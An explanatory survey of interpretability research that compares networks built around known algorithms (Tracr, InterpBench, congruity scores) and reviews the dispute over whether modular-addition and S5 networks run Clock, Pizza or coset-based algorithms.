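With an ordinary trained network, nobody can be sure whether a test of its algorithm gave the right result. Researchers have therefore built networks around algorithms they chose in advance, so that they have a known right answer, or ground truth, to check a method against.

### Compiling a program into weights

RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. Its elementwise operations change each item in a sequence separately, as a transformer's feedforward layers do. Its select-aggregate operations choose, for each position, which positions to read from, and average the values there, as attention heads do. If the third position selects the first two, which hold 10 and 20, its result is 15.

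To sort the list 3, 1, 2, a RASP program counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each item, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the items' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0. A select-aggregate operation then moves each item to its position.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. The compiler makes a graph with a node for each operation and lists the values each node can take. It translates each node into an attention head or a feedforward block, then arranges these in layers so that every value is ready before a later step uses it. Each variable gets its own directions in the activations, so researchers know what every part of the network stores.

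Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the RASP program from compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, so its success rate depends heavily on whether the programs must match or only their input-output behaviour. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes work by Friedman and colleagues, who trained transformers under constraints that made it possible to translate them into readable programs.

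Compiled networks reserve separate space for every variable, which trained networks rarely do. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a linear map that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original stored an item's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. Both networks compute the target positions and then move the items, so they run the same algorithm at the level of the RASP program. If the encoding counts as part of the algorithm, compression changed the algorithm, and the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly.

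### Training a network to keep an algorithm

Interchange interventions can also guide training. In interchange intervention training, researchers choose a high-level causal model and an alignment map in advance. They make the same swap in the causal model and the network, and adjust the network's weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that this training never intervenes on components outside the alignment map. To adapt their example, suppose a network computes 3x + 2 by adding three hidden units with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. If we assign the causal model's only variable to the first unit, every interchange intervention succeeds, because the other two units cancel. But swapping the second unit alone changes the output. Their stricter training also swaps components outside the map and penalises the network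 if this makes its output wrong.

They used this method to make 86 small transformers, 85 with algorithms from RASP programs and one with a simplified version of the indirect-object identification (IOI) circuit from GPT-2 small. The 16 main networks passed every test of both kinds on held-out inputs. These networks were more realistic than compiled ones, in which most weights and activations are zero.

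Having a ground truth made it possible to rank two automatic methods for finding circuits. On these networks, a method that uses interventions clearly outperformed one that learns which components to mask. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no significant difference.

There is some doubt about the ground truth. Setting components outside the circuit to zero had an effect, although replacing them with their average values did not. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable. The training stops outside components from passing on information that varies between inputs, but the rest of the network can still depend on a constant value from them.

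Algorithms other than the built-in one can also fit a network. Network 3 from the previous section passes the ordinary causal test for both "O and not A" and "P or Q". If we leave h1 and h2 outside the map, it fails the stricter test for "P or Q", because on (0, 1), giving h2 its value from (1, 1) changes the answer by lowering the output from 3 to 1. But if we assign h1 and h2 to P along with g1, no units remain outside the map and every intervention succeeds, so both algorithms pass the stricter test too.

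### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva used networks like these to test a way of comparing two networks without identifying either one's algorithm. Since one network can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit many networks, they compare sets of networks instead of individual ones. They call two interpretations equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

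To define an implementation, we choose a layout of variables, a class of alignment maps and a tolerance for output errors. A way of computing those variables belongs to an interpretation's implementation set if some map in the class makes the interpretation an abstraction of the network, within that tolerance.

For example, suppose the maps must use groups of whole units. Network 3 then belongs to the implementation sets of both "O and not A" and "P or Q". If we add two always-zero hidden units to Network 1 so that its layout matches, it belongs only to the first set. So the two interpretations share an implementation but aren't equivalent.

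The sets of implementations may also match approximately. Sun and Toneva measure the distance between two implementations by comparing the values of their variables on the task's inputs. They then compare the sets using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. They also define interpretive compression as the largest distance between two members of one set. It is high when an interpretation allows very different implementations.

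For example, suppose each implementation is a point on a line, and one set contains 0, 1 and 2 while the other contains 1, 2 and 6. Every member of the first set is within 1 of a member of the second, but 6 is 4 away from 2, the nearest member of the first set. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 4, and the compressions are 2 and 5. Without the 6, the Hausdorff distance would be 1, so a single unusual implementation can greatly increase it.

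Compression depends on the level of description. If the interpretation is the whole circuit and we allow only one map, the interpretation has one implementation and compression is zero. If the interpretation contains only the input and output and we allow every map, any network that gives the right answers is an implementation, and compression is at its maximum.

### Telling variants apart

Since we can't list every implementation of a real network's algorithm, Sun and Toneva sample some. Their procedure gives a score called congruity:

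1. In each network, find components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Make two variants of each network by altering those components. The variants should keep the original algorithm, because the circuit is unchanged.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
4. Check whether the first network's two variants are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second network. Score 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't.
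5. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed.
6. Repeat the process with new variants, and let p₁ and p₂ be the average scores in the two directions.

The result is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two networks' variants come from the same set, p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.5 and the congruity is about 1. If every variant is more similar to the other variant of its own network, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the congruity is 0.

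The score can also be 1 when the variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical. The second network's variants each lie 10 units from them in perpendicular directions, so they are about 14 units from one another. Then p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, which gives a congruity of 1.

To compare activations, Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's:

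d(H₁, H₂) = max( min_A ‖A·H₁ − H₂‖, min_B ‖H₁ − B·H₂‖ )

H₁ and H₂ contain the activations from all layers, and A and B are linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. The distance is the larger of the errors in the two directions, so it can reflect a difference in encoding as well as a difference in steps. In the two sorting networks, for example, a linear map can turn the original's separate dimensions for each position into a single number, but no linear map can recover those dimensions from the number. Sun and Toneva reply that their framework also allows a non-linear transformation of the activations before the comparison, though someone would have to choose that transformation.

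### Six ways to detect a permutation

Their first experiment used a task with a known answer. The input is a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and the network must output whether every number appears exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task.

| Algorithm | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sort the list, take the differences between neighbours, and check whether they are all equal |
| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's index to it, and check whether the results are all equal |
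| 3 | Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbours, and check whether the sums are all equal |
| 4 | Sort, and check whether odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Check for two equal numbers, add each number to the next, and check whether the sums are all equal |
| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, and check whether any two counts are equal |

Sun and Toneva call the first four sorting-based and the last two counting-based. Taken literally, the algorithms don't all compute the same function. The first, for instance, would accept ten copies of one number because all the differences would be zero.

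They wrote each algorithm in RASP, compiled it, and used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 variants of it. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads, and activation vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks had over 96% accuracy.

Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The intermediate score of 0.43 seems reasonable, since the four sorting algorithms share their first step and differ in what they do next. They count as one algorithm if we describe them as "sort, then check", and as four if the description includes how each one does the check.

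This is good evidence that the method can recognise an algorithm in networks of different sizes. But all the variants of each algorithm came from one program and were trained to imitate the same compiled network. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would recognise the same algorithm in two independently written programs, or in two networks that had learned it on their own.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

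The second experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters on IOI. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its known IOI circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. However, Pythia-160M was more congruent than expected with GPT-2 medium, as was Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain these cases, but suggested that similarities in the heads that copy names might be responsible.

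They count the overall pattern as a success because it matches the split between the two families that they took from earlier circuit studies. Those studies don't support such a clean split. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that Pythia models also detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the other name. These are essentially the steps Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

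The main difference they reported concerns heads that lower the probability of names already in the sentence. These heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they make the wrong name less likely. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a head in GPT-2 medium that also makes the repeated name less likely, and it contributed more to the right answer than any other head. In this respect GPT-2 medium is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 small, although its circuit otherwise matches GPT-2 small's.

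The circuit in Pythia-160M has no heads that specialise in detecting duplicate words, while the circuits in the larger Pythia models do. Heads also changed roles during training. One head in Pythia-160M stopped copying names after training on about 30 billion word fragments, yet the scores that Tigges and colleagues used to track the three steps stayed stable. Comparing lists of heads would therefore suggest that the algorithm had changed, even though the steps had stayed the same.

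All these models run the same algorithm when it is described as three steps, but the contributions of individual heads differ both within and between the families. A congruity of 0.13 might reflect a difference in algorithm at some level between the families, or something else that distinguishes them. For example, the Pythia models share an architecture and a training set-up, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to IOI.

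This experiment also uses the earlier circuit findings both to choose which heads to alter and to decide the right verdict. As Sun and Toneva point out, the method doesn't need a complete or minimal circuit, only some components that are safe to alter. Researchers can find these with fairly little effort. But if they alter a component that matters, the variant may no longer run the original algorithm.

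### Comparing two tasks

The third experiment compared two tasks in GPT-2. In one, the model names a word's part of speech after seeing examples, such as "noun" for "tree" and "verb" for "run". The other is next-word prediction on 100 sentences from web text. Sun and Toneva expected predictions that depend mainly on grammar to be more congruent with the part-of-speech task.

The average congruity for all next words and punctuation marks was 0.48. Articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from this average. Sentence-ending punctuation scored significantly higher, as did closing brackets and quotation marks, both with a medium effect size. Opening brackets, opening quotation marks and punctuation in general showed only small differences.

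The results mostly fit the prediction, but they can't be checked against a known algorithm. The average of 0.48 is also higher than the 0.43 within the sorting group, even though the algorithms in that group share a sorting step and next-word prediction has no obvious counterpart. A given congruity score therefore doesn't mean the same thing in different experiments.

Merullo and colleagues found more direct evidence that two tasks share steps. They compared the circuits that GPT-2 medium uses for indirect object identification (IOI) and for naming the colour of one of several objects. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 appeared in both. They then intervened on four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the IOI circuit. This raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

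### What the bounds guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove an upper and a lower bound on the distance between two interpretations, based on how similar the networks' activations are. Their main assumptions are that:

- the two networks' outputs differ by no more than a fixed amount;
- a small change in a circuit causes at most a proportionate change in its representation, the simplified series of activations that the method compares;
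- the distance between circuits depends on a fixed summary of their activations, and the representations determine this summary with limited error;
- at every layer, a linear map can predict the output from the representation and the representation from the output, again with limited error.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy. In Network 1, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give the output 0, but their hidden values are (0, 0) and (2, 1), so no map from the output can recover both. The error will generally be large when hidden layers contain intermediate results that can't be determined from the output.

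The upper bound on the distance between two interpretations is the sum of their compressions, the distance between the networks' representations, and the error terms. It assumes that the first network's layout can hold a suitable implementation of the second interpretation. If both compressions are low and the representations are similar, the interpretations must be close. If compression is high, the bound allows them to be far apart. In the example with points on a line, the sets share a member, so the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 2 + 5 + 0 = 7, although the actual distance is 4.

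The lower bound is meant to show that interpretations must differ if the representations differ enough, but it rules nothing out, because it is never above zero and distances can't be negative. Its numerator is the distance between the representations minus an allowance for prediction errors and differences in output, and its denominator is positive. A lemma in the proof shows that, under the same assumptions, the distance between the representations never exceeds this allowance. The evidence that congruity can detect different algorithms comes from the experiments.

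### Why the comparison needs a level

Sun and Toneva fix a level of description because their definition would be trivial without one. They prove that if matching at any level were enough, any two networks with the same outputs on the task would be equivalent, because both networks would share a model with no intermediate variables.

Two other definitions of equivalence fail in similar ways. The first counts two networks as equivalent if both are abstractions of some third network. Such a network always exists, because we can build one that runs both networks side by side and averages their outputs. The second requires a reversible translation between the networks' internal states. Such a translation always exists if each network has a component that doesn't affect its output, because that component can store everything about the other network's internal state. An unused unit also helped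 Network 2 pass the test for the wrong algorithm.

In the congruity procedure, the level depends on which changes researchers treat as harmless when they make the variants. In the GPT-2 and Pythia experiment, they altered only heads outside the circuit, so all of each model's variants kept the original circuit's weights. The definition of equivalence covers every implementation, including networks that perform the same steps with entirely different weights, so these variants sample only a small part of that set.

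## Networks trained on modular addition: one algorithm or several?

A network trained on modular addition receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *n* − 1, and must give the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by *n*. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The network learns its algorithm during training, but the task is simple enough for researchers to write the candidate algorithms as formulas. In 2023 researchers described such networks as running different algorithms, and in 2025 another group argued that they all run the same one.

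Most of these networks are small transformers. They convert each number into a learned list of values called an embedding, combine the two embeddings in an attention layer, and pass the result through a layer of ReLU units. The output layer gives each possible answer *c* a score, called a logit, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

After training, the embeddings usually lie on circles. Each circle places the number *a* at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which is how many times we go round it while counting from 0 to *n*. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why circles are so common. A standard theory of classifiers predicts that a network with 97 possible answers will spread them over 96 dimensions, but their network used only two. They argue that the output weights settle on a circle first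 and the embeddings follow, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is much smaller for a circle. Both of the algorithms in dispute start from circles, so we can't tell from circles alone whether two networks use the same one.

### Adding angles: the Clock algorithm

Neel Nanda and colleagues described the first algorithm in 2023. It adds the two angles, as the hand of a clock does, using two identities from trigonometry:

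cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The output layer multiplies the first result by cos wc and the second by sin wc, then adds the products. The logit for answer *c* is therefore

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. The difficult step is multiplying a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

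### Averaging positions: the Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, also trained transformers with constant attention, which can only average the two embeddings. The average is the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This follows from the identity cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2) and the matching one for sines. The second factors give the midpoint's direction as (x + y)/2, half the angle we want. The shared factor cos((x − y)/2) determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and when it is negative the midpoint is on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

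The network still has to double the angle, and it can do so with absolute values. These are easy for ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle *t*, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| gives an approximate cosine of the full angle, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 gives an approximate sine. Both results shrink in proportion as the midpoint gets closer to the centre, so the distance from the centre remains as an extra factor:

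Pizza logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To compute 10 + 3, the Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm averages the positions (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) to get (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. The two combinations of absolute values are then 0.18 and 0.09. The point with these coordinates lies at about 27°, and the nearest hour is again 1 o'clock.

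The two algorithms produce the same answer but give it different logits. The table lists these logits for the case where the Pizza algorithm doubles the angle exactly.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In each of the last two rows, the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is at the centre. The Pizza algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two sums. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

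### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used *n* = 59 and compared a network with constant attention to one with ordinary attention. Both were perfectly accurate. Two measures separated them:

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical. In the Clock formula, the response to changing one embedding depends on the other, and the similarity between the two responses is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. By this measure, the network with ordinary attention is closer to a Clock than to a Pizza, though it doesn't match the Clock formula exactly.

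Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on *a* − *b*. It is the average spread of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means *a* − *b* accounts for most of the variation, as expected from the extra factor in the Pizza formula.

The researchers also kept only one circle in the embeddings, removing everything else. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% doesn't mean that the network is partly a Clock, because each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits generated from the other, as Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.

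Removing circles also affected the two networks' accuracy differently. With three circles, the constant-attention network answered 91.4% of sums correctly, and the ordinary network answered all of them correctly. With one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on *a* − *b*. This pattern is stronger evidence than a good fit to the logits, because the Pizza formula predicts which sums should fail.

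To find out when each type appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. The change required a larger share in wider networks. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

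These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met the researchers' strict standard for circularity. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### Pizza steps with Clock-like logits

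Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined how the ReLU layer doubles the angle in constant-attention networks. Each neuron measures the midpoint along one direction, given by an angle φ, and its output weights use the angle 2φ. The directions are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

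∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the most closely studied network, the estimate was within 3% to 5% of the true integral.

With constant attention, this network had no way to multiply the embeddings, yet the Clock formula fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the logits that came from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted that part better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85. The difference came from a weaker second wave in most of the neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's logit when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite and lowers it when they are close, which largely cancels the Pizza factor. A network can therefore average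 its embeddings and still produce logits like those of a Clock, so the form of the logits isn't enough to identify the steps that produced them.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two ways to implement a single, more abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers in that range that share a remainder form a set called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

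A single neuron can respond equally to every member of a coset. If *n* is 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to 0, 6, 12, ..., 60, because each step of 6 takes it through exactly one cycle. If *n* is 67, which is prime, no such cosets exist, but a step of 6 still takes the neuron through 66/67 of a cycle, so its response changes only slightly from 0 to 6 and from 6 to 12. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like this an approximate coset.

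They also relabelled the inputs so that each neuron's natural step, 6 in this example, became a step of 1. After this relabelling, a neuron of any frequency traces a single smooth wave. Neurons from constant-attention transformers, ordinary transformers and multilayer perceptrons then looked much the same.

Their abstract algorithm picks a few frequencies at random, gives each one neurons that respond to different approximate cosets, and adds up the neurons' contributions to each answer. A wrong answer may be close to the right one on one frequency's circle but is unlikely to be close on all of them. With *n* = 59 and a single circle, the best wrong answer's score is 99.4% of the right one's.

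The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. McCracken and colleagues modelled each logit as a sum of *m* cosines with random frequencies, so that the right answer scores *m*. They proved that the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough to give a lead of a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability when *n* is 59, and nine are enough when *n* is 5,900.

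In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. The researchers also replaced the neurons of multilayer perceptrons with fitted waves and kept 100% accuracy, even with four layers. In transformers, the later layers needed extra terms that depended on *a* + *b*. When *n* was 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings used many more frequencies, about *n*/2, as earlier work had found.

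The account's weak point is that an approximate coset can have any length. With *n* = 67, a wave that peaks at one of the numbers is positive for 33 of them, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about activating on approximate cosets. The account's main testable claims are therefore that the neurons are sinusoidal and that they use few frequencies between them.

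### Treating a group of neurons as one shape

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, argues that trained networks don't naturally use the Clock algorithm at all. The researchers grouped all the neurons with the same main frequency instead of examining neurons one by one. They treated each group's activations on a pair of inputs as a point, which gave 3,481 points per group for *n* = 59, and examined the shape the points formed.

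One analysis assumes that each first-layer neuron computes cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂) before its ReLU. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the points form a flat disc, which is the set of midpoints in the Pizza algorithm. If they are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps *a* and *b* separate. Neither condition can produce the circle that the Clock algorithm requires, on which only *a* + *b* matters.

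The researchers downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues published. Both had discs, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Tori appeared in a different design, which passes the two embeddings to the ReLU layer side by side instead of combining them first.

They trained 703 networks (703 of each design, according to the appendix) and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. They then compared the distributions of these pairs across designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero for identical distributions.

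| Designs compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 |
| Embeddings added, and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Embeddings added, and ordinary attention | 0.124 |
| Ordinary attention, and embeddings side by side | 0.172 |
| Constant attention, and embeddings side by side | 0.199 |

All these differences, even the smallest, are statistically significant, so the two kinds of transformer are similar but not identical. A count of the holes in the shapes was consistent with this. In networks with one to three layers, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer, and circles became common later.

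The study's appendix gives some support to the view that the networks learn different algorithms. When the researchers recalculated gradient symmetry, constant and ordinary attention differed by 0.78, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Neither measure classified every network correctly, but gradient symmetry still showed a large difference between the designs. The researchers also found that some first-layer neurons in ordinary transformers contain a term that depends on *a* + *b*, and concluded that attention acts as a weak non-linear layer.

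The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. The shape of the points depends only on the activations for pairs of numbers the network can receive as input. A gradient measures how the output would change if an embedding moved slightly, to a position that no number occupies. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same activations on every input and still respond differently to a change in an embedding.

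A network whose values of φ₁ and φ₂ are spread over the torus can have high distance irrelevance without multiplying anything, which also complicates the use of that measure. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with independent, random φ₁ and φ₂ give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as their number grows. These neurons only add waves, as in the Pizza algorithm, but their average contribution over all values of φ₁ and φ₂ depends only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so the extra factor disappears.

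Sager and colleagues trained networks with about 15 learning rules, using separate inputs for the two numbers, and concluded that every rule that succeeded led to the same algorithm. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula explained almost no extra variance. This is good evidence against the Pizza algorithm, but it doesn't show that the networks multiply coordinates as a Clock does. Sager and colleagues use "the same algorithm" more broadly, to mean a shared computation based on waves. The Clock formula explained between 42% and 90% of the variance in the logits, depending on the learning rule, but the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly in the two sets of networks where they checked.

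Other recent work hasn't settled on whether these networks learn one algorithm or several. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to modular multiplication, cites Zhong and colleagues as having shown that several algorithms exist, and the approximate Chinese Remainder account as having unified them.

### The same dispute about permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which each element's effect can be undone. Another group is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five items, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Researchers also proposed two different algorithms for networks trained on S5.

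Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock by proposing that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, instead found that the input to almost every neuron took only a few values, each corresponding to a coset. For example, grouping the 120 reorderings of five items by where they send the first item gives five cosets of 24. McCracken and colleagues treat this finding as refuting the matrix account.

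*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both descriptions are true of the same neurons. The five items can be represented by five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each reordering of the items by a matrix that moves these points onto one another. A neuron's input measures how far along some fixed direction one of the points ends up. Because the matrix moves the point, this input is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also has at most five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues found, because the point can land in only five places. Neither account fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

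### Checking an interpretation with a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning each one into a proof about the network's accuracy, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced. It works as follows:

1. Use the interpretation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find a lower limit on the right answer's lead over the others in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
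4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is greater than the difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

The accuracy guarantee holds even if the interpretation is wrong, though a bad interpretation makes it weaker. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives a perfect guarantee, so an interpretation has to provide one with less computation. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so step 2 takes a single run.

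They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. The coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own account gave an average bound of 50.4%, and computing it took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks with a bound of 0% visibly departed from the account. Some lacked neurons that it requires, and in others the fixed direction varied between neurons that should have shared it. Among the 55% of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%.

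All 100 networks had both single-neuron properties, one from the matrix account and one from the coset account. The networks are therefore alike in what their individual neurons respond to, but only about half are known to fit a description that includes how the neurons work together. Yip and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their account of the Pizza network with a related kind of proof. Without trying every input, they could guarantee that the error was below 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, although the actual error was only 3% to 5%.

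A low guarantee isn't strong evidence against an interpretation, because whoever turns the informal account into a calculation may make assumptions that are too pessimistic. Passing causal tests, in turn, was only weak evidence for the coset account. Stander and colleagues had supported the account with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which it can't be true, the results pointed in the same direction.

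Wu and colleagues' account also explained why networks trained on S5 learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which the matrix account couldn't explain. The first set needs five points and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and at least 100. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since developed a more general theory of how networks learn such matrices for finite groups.

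### Whether the sides disagree about facts or levels

Part of the dispute over modular addition is factual. Zhong and colleagues say that ordinary transformers multiply the coordinates of the two embeddings, while the study of neuron shapes found that the first ReLU layer receives something close to a plain average. An interchange intervention could help settle this. We could run a network on one pair, such as 10 and 3 on the clock face, and replace the input to its ReLU layer with the input that layer receives for 6 and 7. The right answer is 1 for both pairs, so both algorithms predict the same answer after the swap, and the test can distinguish them only if logits count as output. On any one circle, the Clock formula predicts an unchanged logit, while the Pizza formula predicts a rise from 0.26 to 0.97.

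McCracken and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues mainly about the level of description. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could differ, and compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently, which is a case of multiple realizability. In an appendix, they place their abstract algorithm at Marr's top level, but every accurate network for this task is the same at that level. Their algorithm also specifies waves and a small number of frequencies, so it fits better as a coarse description at Marr's middle level.

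The study of neuron shapes also claims more broadly that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle. The torus represents all pairs (*a*, *b*) and the circle all answers, so this map is modular addition in geometric form. Any accurate network with circular inputs and outputs computes it, whatever its intermediate steps. Calling two such networks the same on this basis therefore adds nothing to saying that both are accurate.

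The approximate Chinese Remainder account excludes some networks, such as a table that stores the answer to every pair and uses no waves. Read literally, it also excludes the single-layer networks that learn about *n*/2 frequencies. It is less clear whether the account covers networks whose input weights follow square waves, which jump between two values. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks of this kind can reach perfect accuracy in the limit of many neurons. A square wave can pick out an approximate coset but isn't a sinusoid, so the answer depends on which part of the account we treat as essential.

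*Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) reports another possible exception in very small networks with *n* = 17 and two-dimensional embeddings. Depending on the strength of weight decay, between 0 and 18 of every 100 networks arranged their embeddings in a circle. Many of the others formed grids, where equal steps between numbers correspond to equal steps along straight lines. A neuron responding to position on a grid would follow a sawtooth pattern rather than a smooth wave. But most of these grids were flawed, and the networks without circles averaged at most 52% accuracy on held-out pairs, so they are weak examples of a different solution to the task.

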